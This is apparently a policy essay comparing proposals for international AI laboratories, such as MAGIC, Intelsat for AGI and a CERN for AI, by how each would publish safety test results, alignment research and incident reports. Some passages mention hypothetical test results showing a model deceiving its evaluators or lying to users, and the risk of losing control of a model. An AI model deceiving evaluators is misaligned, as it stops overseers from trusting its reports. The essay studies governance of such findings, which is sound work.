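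This defence works fairly well for secure programmes, where the main danger is a delay that the Executive Director could end by approving the release. It works less well for open programmes, because a panel that reviews them every few months may not see a dangerous paper until its authors have posted it online, and the laboratory can't take it back. Researchers in open programmes would need to recognise the danger themselves and know whom to tell, and neither report includes instructions for this.

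### What has happened to the plan since

Petropoulos and colleagues never mention RAID. They may have assumed it would exist, since they refer readers to the 2024 report for the lower tier. But none of the governing and advisory bodies they describe has the job of collecting incident reports. The Director of Security and the Scaling and Deployment Board could deal with dangerous abilities in the laboratory's own models, but a company that had an accident would have nobody to report it to. The 2025 plan therefore handles incident reports worse than its predecessor did, although it handles evaluation results better.

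The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) does not appear to have revised the plan in 2026. Its *Annual Report 2025*, published in July 2026, still presents the January 2025 blueprint as its case for a CERN for AI. CFG announced in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* that it was moving this work to an independent foundation called Arq. Max Reddel, who co-wrote both reports, leads Arq, so any new version would probably come from there.

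Open and secure research may end up in different institutions. In its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations wanted the Commission's RAISE initiative to house both. France, Germany and the Commission have since planned a separate non-profit laboratory, the European Frontier AI Initiative, to launch in early 2026. Its early research priorities include AI agents and physical AI, according to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*.

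In *Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations welcomes the new laboratory and wants it to do the security-sensitive and dual-use research, while RAISE coordinates Europe's existing researchers. The Centre warns about espionage and theft but proposes no rule for releasing findings, though it refers readers to its earlier work on transparent governance. In a single institution, one Executive Director could decide to share a secure programme's finding with the open programmes. With two institutions, the secure laboratory would have to give the finding to a separately managed organisation, and it might have little reason to do so unless its founders required it.

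## Proposals that keep research closed unless it passes review

Under Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal, MAGIC would keep its research inside until someone had checked that it was safe to share, whereas Petropoulos and colleagues want managers to justify each decision to keep research secret. Both groups fear spies equally, but Hausenloy and colleagues also think that some safety research is dangerous in itself.

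### How a safer design could strengthen other models

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC look for ways to get the same abilities from smaller black-box models. Their reason is that nobody can be sure what today's models can do, and some abilities were discovered only after millions of people had started using them. But a developer who applied the same methods to the largest black-box models might get a much more capable model that was no easier to understand, so the proposal would have MAGIC's research "thoroughly vetted" before anyone shares it.

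The argument depends heavily on a guess that the methods would carry over to the largest models. Some probably would, but a method that breaks one narrow task into parts that people can check may do little for a general-purpose model. Hausenloy and colleagues claim only that the methods could carry over, and concede that there is little empirical evidence for safer architectures so far. Real cases of safety research that sped up AI would be better evidence than a hypothetical one.

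The conclusion is also much broader than the example. People don't learn how to get more out of a smaller black box from a test that catches a model lying to its users or from a report of a break-in. Hausenloy and colleagues have no separate rule for test results or incident reports, so these would presumably wait for the same review as a new training method.

They would share MAGIC's products more freely. They expect the first ones to be scientific breakthroughs from narrow AI systems, such as a successor to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. MAGIC would check that a breakthrough posed no safety risk and then give it to all the members, since an extra copy costs almost nothing. A member state might therefore get a new cancer treatment from MAGIC long before it learned how MAGIC kept its models under control.

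Hausenloy and colleagues don't say who would do the vetting. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil want innovation to go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" determine that it would be safe and beneficial. The same people might approve publications, but world leaders won't read technical papers, so the experts would have to decide. If the experts worked at MAGIC, they would be reviewing their colleagues' research and sometimes their own.

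### What the staff would sign

MAGIC's scientists would sign strict non-disclosure agreements, with penalties that include prison, and non-compete clauses that would stop them from working on similar AI projects after they left. The laboratory would keep its sensitive systems off the internet and monitor how its staff lived. As a precedent, Hausenloy and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which they say watches nuclear scientists' finances, psychological fitness and personal connections for early signs of an insider threat.

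These rules would make it hard to correct a bad decision by the reviewers. Petropoulos and colleagues would protect whistleblowers, but Hausenloy and colleagues make no exception for them. A scientist who thought that MAGIC had suppressed an alarming test result could complain to a superior or risk prison by disclosing it. The scientist might not know about the result, because staff would work in separate compartments.

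Hausenloy and colleagues argue that secret information can stay secret if a government tries hard enough, and cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, passed details of its design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. They also mention security clearances for CERN scientists who handle classified information, although CERN's Convention requires the laboratory to publish its results.

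The MAGIC proposal acknowledges that it would hinder safety research. To reduce this harm, it suggests that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, although this would make security harder. The idea comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, who also argued in the Journal of Democracy in 2023 for a network of publicly governed laboratories.

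A network would recover some of the variety that a single laboratory loses, but only if its members read one another's work. If every paper needed a full review before the laboratories could share it, they would mostly work alone and might repeat one another's mistakes. A network would probably need two reviews, a quick one for sharing papers among the laboratories and a slower one for releasing them to anyone else. Ten laboratories would at least have scientists who could review a paper without having worked on it.

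Another part of the plan seems to require MAGIC to publish safety techniques. Hausenloy and colleagues expect developers to learn to build powerful models with less computing power. MAGIC's members would then lower the limit on what others may train, and a monitoring agency would make sure that "the best safety techniques are being followed". This presumably applies to developers outside MAGIC, since the limit would constrain them. They could hardly follow techniques that MAGIC had discovered and kept secret.

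### A Narrow Path and GUARD

*A Narrow Path* (2024) is a longer plan from ControlAI, a campaign group led by Andrea Miotti, who also helped design MAGIC. In its first phase, countries would pass laws to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they would create international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between governments. In the third, scientists would work out how to build transformative AI that stays under human control. The plan's joint laboratory, GUARD, would do advanced research that its would-be competitors would be banned from doing.

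The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* contains no rule on releasing safety findings and gives no institution power over publication. A summary is the wrong place to look for such details, so the full plan may still include them.

The plan's general aims suggest reasons both to publish research and to withhold it, though this is inference. The third phase calls for a "robust science and metrology of intelligence". Metrology is the science of measurement, and measurements are more useful when other people can repeat them, so this suggests that GUARD would publish at least its methods for testing models. But the plan would also forbid AIs from improving other AIs, so if GUARD discovered a better way to automate AI research while studying that danger, it would have good reason to withhold it.

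The 20-year pause would also make reviewing harder. A paper published in the first year would still be available in the twentieth, when chips would probably be far better and cheaper, so reviewers would have to consider what someone could do with it then as well as when it was published.

One reader of the plan suggested that GUARD could sell shares and charge for access to its models, to make industry more willing to accept it. GUARD would then hold commercial secrets as well as dangerous ones, and its reviewers would need to tell the two apart.

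### Sharing with allies and members

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts and supports a government-led American AGI project. He wants it to guard its algorithms as closely as its model weights, because a rival that learned the algorithms could get far more out of its own computers. He would bring in close allies through an arrangement like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. A wider group of countries would get some of the peaceful benefits in return for not building superintelligence themselves.

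Under the Quebec Agreement, neither the United States nor Britain could tell a third party anything about the bomb without the other's consent. If a joint AGI project copied this rule, each ally could veto the release of a safety finding, and the more allies there were, the less the project would probably release. This is an inference from Aschenbrenner's model, not a rule that he proposes. Smaller allies could also lose access to joint research. In 1946 Congress passed a law that largely cut Britain off from American atomic research, including work that had begun as a joint effort.

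The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (2026) would give members more power. It builds on MAGIC and would gather most of the world's advanced computing power in a few secure facilities under an international organisation. National authorities would continuously oversee the organisation, and a large enough minority of members could vote to force it to pause its AI development. A minority of perhaps 30% could also switch off computing facilities remotely.

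To use these powers sensibly, governments would need to see the test results that might justify a pause, and a warning that arrived after months of review would be of little use. The strategy also calls for members to share knowledge of any technologies that the AIs invent. It is therefore considerably more open than MAGIC, at least towards governments. But none of these arrangements would require the organisation to tell the public anything, and researchers in non-member countries might learn no more than they would from MAGIC.

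### A laboratory that would be mostly open

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* describes a lab that would have some of the same security as these proposals, but doesn't really belong with them. The lab would be a consortium of states and AI companies and would need at least $15 billion to start. Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist, leads the campaign for it. The lab's staff would go through stricter checks than those at the most critical nuclear and biological laboratories, and member states would pass laws against leaking what the staff learned.

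Even so, the Lab would require open source code for nearly all the critical software in an AI system, and open designs for the hardware. Independent experts would review the security of the most important components. Anyone running the code on a server would have to prove that it matched the published version. Current practice lacks this check, so a company can publish one program and run a different one.

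The exceptions would be components that could do great harm if they spread, such as the weights of dangerously powerful language models. For these, the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative proposes "translucent" oversight, modelled on the legislative committees that review a country's intelligence secrets. Experts chosen by the member states would work with independent researchers to inspect the secret components and handle the question of whether they were safe to release. The Lab would therefore have something close to a deciding body that included outsiders, which is more than MAGIC offers.

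However, the rule covers source code and components, and no separate rule covers test results or incident reports. If the Lab publishes the code for its training methods, it will probably publish most of its alignment research too, since the two overlap heavily. It might also publish much capability information. The Lab plans to earn money by licensing its intellectual property, and participating companies would get permanent access to it. The licenses and the access would both be worth less if the Lab gave most of the code away, so its managers would have a commercial reason to widen the exceptions.

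### How the 1946 plans would have released atomic secrets

Guerreschi's group calls the Baruch Plan of 1946 the most appropriate inspiration for its Lab. The plan was an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. It was based on *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal wrote most of the report, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the board's most influential member.

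The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant whose work could lead to a bomb. Countries could carry out safer activities, such as medical research, under licence. Only the Authority could research atomic explosives, partly so that its inspectors would know what to look for. This monopoly is similar to the one MAGIC would have.

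At the time, the United States had the only atomic bombs and most of the knowledge of how to make them. The report proposed releasing this knowledge in stages. The United States would first disclose what other governments needed to understand and debate the plan. Once a treaty had set up the Authority, the United States would give it the information it needed for each new task, beginning with its survey of raw materials. The United States could withhold the details of bomb design until late in the process.

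Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June 1946. He kept the stages and made further disclosures depend on ratification of the treaty. He also wanted swift punishment for violators that no Security Council veto could block. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first. It abstained when the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted on the plan that December, and the plan went no further. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's view that the plan came close to achieving its goals is generous.

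Under the 1946 plans, information would be released when the Authority reached the next stage, whereas a reviewer at MAGIC would judge whether a particular finding was safe to share and might refuse forever. Acheson and Lilienthal's group also thought there would be no more atomic secrets once the system was fully working, because countries could not control a technology together unless they all understood it. The MAGIC proposal takes its monopoly from this tradition but does not promise eventual openness.

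A joint AGI project could also share its safety research in stages. It might give members its test methods when they signed the treaty, its full test results when they opened their data centres to inspection, and its alignment techniques when inspectors were satisfied that nobody was training large models in secret. But the Soviet objection would still apply, because the leading AI country would keep its advantage until the stages were complete, while the others gave up their own projects in return for a promise.

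### Why review before publishing

The best argument for reviewing research before publishing it is that nobody can take back a publication. MAGIC can later publish a finding it withheld by mistake, but if it publishes a dangerous method, people will copy the paper within minutes, and some of them will be beyond the reach of any treaty. When reviewers don't know whether a method is dangerous, waiting gives them time to find out.

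Two papers that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. One might show how to shrink a model's black box on a narrow task, and another how to extend such methods to general tasks. The two teams might not know about each other's work, especially in a compartmentalized laboratory, but a central reviewer could see both papers. This seems a better argument for reviewing everything than the one Hausenloy and colleagues give, because it explains why it isn't enough for researchers to flag their own dangerous results.

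Delaying publication can also do irreversible harm, because another developer might have an accident that the withheld technique would have prevented. Reviewers are likely to give this risk too little weight. They would get the blame if a paper they had approved helped someone build a dangerous model, but few people would ever know if they refused a paper that would have prevented an accident. A review with no deadline and no appeal would therefore tend to keep too much secret, even if every reviewer was honest and competent. The MAGIC proposal includes neither a deadline nor an appeal.

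### Do outsiders need the findings?

The main objection to closed research is that other developers would lose safety knowledge they need. Supporters of MAGIC, unlike the European planners, can reply that no outsider would need its alignment techniques, because MAGIC would be the only place in the world where anyone may build advanced AI.

If the monopoly is complete, this is a good reply about alignment research. It works less well for test results, since governments would want to know whether the monopoly itself was safe. It also weakens the original argument for secrecy. Hausenloy and colleagues want to withhold the smaller-black-box method because somebody might apply it to the largest models, but if nobody outside MAGIC can train or run such models, no outsider can misuse the method. It would be inconsistent for supporters to assume that outside developers exist only when discussing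 the dangers of publishing, and not the benefits.

Supporters of these proposals can answer that secrecy is insurance in case the monopoly later fails. That is reasonable, but if the monopoly fails, outsiders will need the safety research too. The argument therefore has to hold when the monopoly is incomplete, which could happen in several ways.

The monopoly would be incomplete at the start. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first impose their own moratoriums, which could later become the basis for a treaty. Until then, developers elsewhere could keep training models. Existing models would also remain. The largest were about as capable as GPT-4 when they wrote the proposal, but companies have since released much stronger ones, and anybody can download the weights of some of them. A moratorium on training wouldn't remove those copies,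 and their owners could still use a published method to make them safer or more powerful.

The limit on training would also weaken over time. The Multi-Sovereign strategy estimates that better training methods make a given amount of computation go about three times as far each year. If the limit were 10^24 operations, as in *Taking control*, then after two years a legal training run could match one that would have needed 9 × 10^24 operations at the start, close to the roughly 10^25 used for GPT-4. To keep legal models from improving, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. After five years it would be about 4 × 10^21, and far more companies and universities could break it.

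Secrecy would probably slow outsiders' progress in making training more efficient, because they couldn't test their ideas on large models or learn from MAGIC's discoveries. This supports closed research, and Hausenloy and colleagues could have emphasised it more. But it applies to methods that make training more efficient, and is no reason to withhold a warning that a common training method teaches models to deceive their users.

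Finally, someone might cheat. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous bioweapons programme, whose true size Western governments learned only from defectors. A secret AI project might be harder to find than a weapons plant if its developers could spread the work over many ordinary data centres. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a 2025 talk that proposes a treaty restricting AI research, argues that the treaty should cover the whole world because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. If that's right, even MAGIC's members would benefit from a cheat's model being safe.

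MAGIC couldn't privately warn a project it didn't know about, so it could reach secret developers only by publishing the warning. They might ignore it, since people who break a treaty to win a race may not stop for safety research. But they also wouldn't want to lose control of their own model, so it would be in their interest to use a technique that prevented this and was easy to adopt.

The reply therefore fails for much of what MAGIC would learn, unless its monopoly is nearly perfect. It is most convincing for alignment methods that also make models much more capable, because publishing one might add more to a secret project's power than to its safety, and least convincing for warnings about methods that outsiders already use. MAGIC could decide in advance which findings to release if inspectors discovered a secret project. But learning a new technique and building it into a model takes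 time, and the developers might have finished training before inspectors found them.

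## Proposals that leave publication to their members' votes

MAGIC would keep its research secret unless it passed a review, whereas CERN has to publish its results. Several newer plans set no default and leave the members to decide what to publish. They describe who would join and sometimes how the members would vote. The most detailed is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher Will MacAskill wrote for Forethought.

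### What Intelsat for AGI leaves out

Forethought's draft treaty would require the project to evaluate its models extensively to reduce the risk of losing control of them, and the models must not be able to help anyone develop a new bioweapon. The treaty has no rule on who would see the results, and none on alignment research or incident reports. The rest of the plan doesn't cover these either, so readers can only infer what the project would publish from its rules on ownership and voting.

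The project would own all its intellectual property, so a contractor such as OpenAI or Anthropic that discovered a better alignment technique would presumably need permission to publish it.

The draft treaty lists nine kinds of "major decision" that need two-thirds of the votes, including choosing the contractor, deploying a model, releasing its weights and passing intellectual property to a private company. All other decisions need a simple majority. Publishing a safety finding is not on the list, so it would probably need only a simple majority. Oddly, it would then be harder for members to give one company the rights to an alignment technique than to publish the technique for every company in the world.

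Because the list gives only examples, a member that disliked this could argue that publishing an important finding is also a major decision. The treaty doesn't appoint anyone to settle that dispute. If the members settled it by an ordinary vote, the United States would win.

### How the votes add up

Governments would vote according to their equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not attacked members or trained very large models without permission. Governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only governments' shares would carry votes.

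With 52% of the vote, the United States could decide alone whether to publish a safety finding. For example, if tests showed that the project's newest model had deceived its evaluators, the United States could block publication even if all eight allies wanted to warn the world. It could also publish an alignment technique that the allies thought was too dangerous to release.

Releasing model weights would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States might still be able to approve it alone, depending on whether shares that carry no votes count towards the total, which Forethought doesn't explain. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares weren't counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points of equity, or 67.5%, and could pass a major decision alone. The same would be true on the project's first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23%, if unsold shares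 didn't count.

It is also unclear whether countries in good standing would vote. They would hold equity but need not be members, and the draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the extra benefits of membership. Most would be too small for a seat on the board of governors anyway, since a seat requires more than 1% of the investment in the project.

| What counts towards the total | American share of the vote | Enough for a major decision? |
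|---|---|---|
| All equity | 52% | No |
| All equity except the 23%, which companies have bought or nobody has | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders' equity only | 77.6% | Yes |
| Founders' equity and the 23%, all bought by governments | 57.8% | No |

If only voting shares counted toward the total, the United States would lose its two-thirds majority once other governments together held more than 26 points. The founders and the countries in good standing would start with a combined 25 points, so governments would have to buy more than one of the 23 points on sale. If countries in good standing had no vote, governments would have to buy more than 11.

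Forethought probably didn't intend to let the United States release weights alone. Its summary gives the country 52% of the votes, which suggests that all the equity counts. The main text also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. With nine founders, that means six, so the United States would need at least five allies. But the draft treaty, the part governments would sign, leaves out the two-thirds condition.

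Allies might respond by asking to add safety findings to the list of major decisions. This would help stop the United States from publishing something dangerous on its own, but it wouldn't help allies who want more openness. The other members would hold at most 48% of the votes if all the equity counted, so they could never publish anything against American wishes. If secrecy worries them more, they should ask for the opposite rule, under which the project publishes a safety finding unless two-thirds of the votes are for withholding it.

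Members could put a duty to report test results in the project's responsible scaling policy, which sets out the precautions a developer will take as its models become more capable. The policy would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States' allies could refuse to approve it until it included this duty, but only if the United States didn't hold two-thirds of the votes by itself.

A government also needs to know that a finding exists before it can call for a vote on it. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, and the contractor would probably be an American company, so an ally might never hear about a break-in at an American data centre. On this point, the draft treaty is much weaker than the treaties that governed the real Intelsat.

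### How the original Intelsat shared information

Intelsat's founders signed their first treaty in August 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen important decisions required another 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so the United States needed some European support for these decisions. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. This is some reason not to predict an AGI project's decisions from vote shares alone, although its members would probably have more to disagree about.

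The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) required Intelsat's contracts to include a promise to disclose all inventions and technical data that came directly from the work, so sharing this information didn't depend on winning a vote. Members, and companies within their borders, could then use it for Intelsat's satellites without paying royalties. The governing committee could make exceptions.

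COMSAT, the American company that managed the system, had to give any representative on the committee the information they needed to do their job. Under a similar rule, the Canadian governor of an AGI project could ask the contractor for its test results without first persuading Washington. That right seems more valuable to a small member than a few extra votes.

The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, made it harder to withhold information. Under the text published by Malta's foreign ministry, Intelsat's board could depart from the sharing rules only in exceptional cases. The board had to be convinced that Intelsat would otherwise suffer, and usually also that the contractor had already made a conflicting promise to someone else. If a member asked, Intelsat had to say which inventions were available and roughly what they were. It also had to offer every member the same terms,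 so it could not share more with its closest allies.

A member that thought Intelsat had broken these rules could take it to arbitration. Each side chose one arbitrator, and those two chose a third from a panel of legal experts. Their ruling was binding, and they could overturn a decision that violated the agreements. The hearings were private, so members could argue about sensitive information without making it public.

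These rights covered members and people within their jurisdictions, not the general public. An AGI project that copied them would tell Japan about a dangerous test result but might not tell Brazil or India unless they joined. Intelsat's rules also concerned inventions and technical data, so they would fit alignment research and perhaps evaluation results better than accident reports.

### Why an AGI project might share less

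Forethought expects AGI to matter far more to armed forces than communications satellites did, and thinks the United States may be less willing to share it. Even if the members voted to share a finding among themselves, the law might prevent it. American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite systems, and similar rules might apply to an AGI project. Forethought suggests giving full access to a small group of founders and less to everyone else, which is the kind of unequal treatment that Intelsat's later rules prohibited.

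In an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a reader argued that a project with many members would find it hard, perhaps impossible, to stop the technology from spreading, and that this might make the whole idea undesirable. The reply was that an AGI project need not share everything the way Intelsat did. It could encrypt the model weights, give each founder only a piece, and require strong security from its contractors. The reply added that some spread might be good, because it would prevent a few countries from holding all the power.

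This is a sensible answer about weights, but it doesn't settle much about safety findings, because a report that a model lied to its testers doesn't let anyone run the model. Forethought leaves the question of how to hold back dangerous technology while spreading beneficial technology to future work, and has since said it doesn't plan to continue most of this research.

Intelsat also made an exception for dangerous technology. Its contractors didn't have to disclose anything about rockets, because a rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a nuclear warhead. The exception was fairly easy to write, since a satellite and its rocket are separate machines. A similar exception would be harder to write in an AGI treaty, because alignment techniques and training methods are not separate in this way.

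### The bridge powers' Blueprint

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, whose 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Holger Hoos, proposes a partnership of countries that have plenty of AI researchers and computing power but can't individually keep up with the United States and China. On publication, it says only that "research findings could be regularly shared among members". This is a suggestion, and it does not distinguish safety warnings from better training methods. The paper proposes no rule on releasing safety findings to outsiders.

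The Blueprint proposes that governments oversee the partnership while appointed managers run it, but it doesn't assign votes. It leaves the founding members to decide whether to license the models, release them openly or run them from a central facility. If the founders also decided what research to release, the result would depend on voting rules that nobody has written yet. They might weight votes partly by financial contribution, as the Centre for Future Generations suggests for its laboratory, which would give the largest funders the most influence over publication.

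The partnership would have commercial reasons to keep some safety research to itself. The Blueprint says that businesses want more reliable AI than they can now buy, and that the partnership could meet this demand. If the partnership sells reliability, its methods for making models reliable would be valuable trade secrets. The Blueprint notes that leading AI companies depend more on secrecy than on patents, and proposes that members share the industrial secrets they develop together. Companies in member countries might then get a new alignment technique years before companies elsewhere.

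Customers would want evidence that the models were reliable, so the partnership would have a good reason to publish test results that made its models look trustworthy. It would have a weaker reason to publish the other results.

The proposal also aims to recruit researchers who dislike the secrecy of today's AI companies by offering them a project based on transparency and safety. These researchers might push for publication once they joined. But they would be harder to recruit if the partnership's founders hadn't yet decided whether to let them publish their work.

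A note argues that members with different interests would find it hard to withhold everything. This is plausible for access to models, since some member would usually want to share them with a friend or trading partner. It is less convincing for incident reports. If thieves copied the partnership's best model, all the members might be embarrassed and prefer to say nothing.

In the autumn of 2026, writers on the subject were still trying to get governments to work together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help advance cooperation, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends binding agreements on public purchasing. Governments that bought AI together could demand a model's test results before paying, without having to build a laboratory first.

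### Airbus for AI

Public AI's *Airbus for AI* is named after the European aircraft maker that several governments set up to compete with Boeing. It calls for AI that serves the public and has a credible business model. Public AI (2025) describes a multilateral laboratory "for the rest of the world" and complains that large-model development is becoming opaque again. According to a column in the Dhaka Courier, the laboratory's main product would be a family of open-source base models.

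A base model has learned from a huge amount of text but has not yet had most of the training that teaches it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Openly releasing the laboratory's base models would let outsiders test them, but it would also reveal capability information.

Much of the alignment research might then happen outside the laboratory, at the companies and public bodies that turned the base models into products. They would learn which training methods worked and which failed, and a publication rule that covered only the laboratory would not apply to those findings.

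### A company with foreign shareholders

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, doubts that governments could set up a new international institution quickly enough if AGI is close. His 2025 Open Global Investment model would leave AGI development to one or more companies and encourage people and governments around the world to buy shares in them. The host government, probably the United States, would have the main responsibility for oversight, so the model is an alternative to a joint AGI project.

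In one of Bostrom's illustrations, some of the company's shares carry one vote, some ten and some a thousand. The company could reserve the shares with more votes for founders or for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. But shareholders normally choose directors and don't vote on individual research papers, so managers would probably decide which safety findings to publish, within any limits the host state's disclosure and security laws imposed.

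Foreign governments might have more influence as regulators than as shareholders. Bostrom points out that they could keep the company out of their markets until it complied with local law. The European Union could demand a model's test results as a condition of sale without owning any shares. This would work less well for a small country whose market the company could do without. It also wouldn't cover a model the company used only for its own research, which might be its most capable.

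### Should the founders settle the question first?

There are good reasons for a proposal to leave its publication rule undecided. The rule matters only if governments agree to build something together, and a dispute over secrecy could delay that agreement. Intelsat's founders signed their interim treaty two years after Congress passed the law that created COMSAT. They moved that fast partly because they negotiated in a small group and put off some disagreements. If AGI arrives within a few years, a joint project may not have much longer than two years.

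Detailed rules could also go out of date. Forethought would let the project it proposes change the limit on members' training runs as algorithms improve, and a list of safe research topics would need frequent revision for the same reason.

But the Intelsat treaty that governments agreed in a hurry did require contractors to disclose their inventions. Its drafters didn't know what engineers would invent over the next decade, but they made sharing the default, excluded rockets and let a committee make exceptions. An AGI treaty could do the same for safety findings in a few sentences, so neither haste nor changing technology is a good excuse for having no rule.

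Leaving the matter to a later vote also favours whoever has the most votes, which in Forethought's plan is clearly the United States. Shared ownership might make the problem worse, because news of a serious accident could reduce the value of every member's share. Even countries in good standing would receive a share of the profits. But they would also suffer if the project lost control of a model, and the more seriously they took that danger, the more they would want to know about accidents.

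Waiting made more sense for America's allies in 1964 than it would with AGI. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for a better deal later, and they got one when the permanent agreements capped the American vote at 40%. Forethought acknowledges that with AGI the lead might grow instead. Its draft treaty would let the interim arrangements last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first.

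By then the allies might have little left to bargain with. The United States depends on Dutch machines to make advanced chips, but Forethought notes that this could change if it developed its own industry or already had enough chips to build AGI. Allies that want a right to see test results should therefore ask for it before they sign.

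## Whether safety findings can be released without spreading capabilities

An ally with access to a joint project's safety findings may also learn from them how to build a more powerful model. Juijn and colleagues consider this risk small enough to put interpretability in their open tier. Hausenloy and colleagues would hold all research for review, because a method for making small models understandable might also make large ones more capable. Neither group offers much evidence. The available evidence is patchy, and it is more reassuring about incident reports and many test results than about alignment research.

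### Alignment research that improved the models

The clearest case of overlap is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that score well. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly as safety work. It let people teach a goal they could recognise but not write down, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to language models, along with example answers written by people. Its raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Later that year the company used RLHF to make ChatGPT.

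Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give RLHF as an example of a safety technique with "capability externalities", meaning that it also improves performance. That improvement would matter just as much to a company that wanted a better product, or to a rival government, even if RLHF mostly drew out abilities the models already had.

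Suppose a joint project had invented RLHF in secret. If it followed CERN's rule, it would have published the method and helped to start a commercial race. MAGIC's reviewers would probably have withheld it, and developers elsewhere would have continued to build models that were worse at following instructions, including instructions to refuse dangerous requests. It isn't obvious which would have been the bigger mistake.

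Interpretability provides a less dramatic example of safety research aiding capabilities. In March 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it before will follow again. That December, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used this behaviour to test a possible alternative to the transformer, the design behind most language models. The alternative did badly, so they designed a new component, H3, to fix the weakness. A small model that combined H3 with parts of the transformer then predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same size.

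So knowing how a model works can suggest how to build a better one, but it is much less clear how often this happens. One example is thin evidence about a whole field. Fu and Dao's team also used an older kind of memory test, so they might have found the weakness without Anthropic's work.

In a 2023 essay on whether to publish interpretability research, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan found no general answer. They thought the decision should depend on how much the work helps alignment compared with how easily someone could use it to advance capabilities. They recommended showing riskier work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. A joint project could do the same, but its reviewers would have to guess each paper's uses in advance. For example, the paper on induction heads explained existing models, so a reviewer would have had to imagine someone using it to test a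 different design.

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, warns that even if nine developers in ten are careful, the careless tenth may be the most likely to build and release powerful models, so publishing for everyone helps careless developers disproportionately. *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster progress also hurts safety research, because if developers replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work.

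The overlap between safety and capabilities at least helps safety techniques spread. Careless developers rarely make sacrifices for safety, but they will adopt a safety technique that also improves their product. Companies adopted RLHF quickly for this reason. A technique with no commercial value would be safer to publish, but fewer of the developers who most need it would use it.

### How much safety tests overlap with capability

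In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the overlap between safety and capabilities. Researchers often use benchmarks, or standard tests, to show progress on safety, and the paper examined whether these tests measure anything besides general ability.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then used principal component analysis to calculate the single score that best captured the differences between the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they treated it as a model's general capability. Next, they calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse. They counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the ordinary tests had an average correlation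 of 67.5% with one another.

| What a high score means | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises what is ethical | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| It avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| It gives good answers in conversation | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Its confidence matches its accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| It resists people's attempts to get round its safeguards | Human jailbreaks | −31.4% |
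| It doesn't just tell users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. A technique that raises a model's TruthfulQA score may simply make it better at answering questions, so a project that published the technique as safety research could be giving away capability information. More capable models were more sycophantic, however, so reducing sycophancy probably involves something other than making models more capable.

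However, the study compares finished models, while a publication rule has to cover techniques. More capable models score higher on TruthfulQA, but a developer might also raise the score by training a model to admit ignorance, which would add little to its abilities. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a technique is safe to publish. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, so the argument over induction heads can't be settled from their results.

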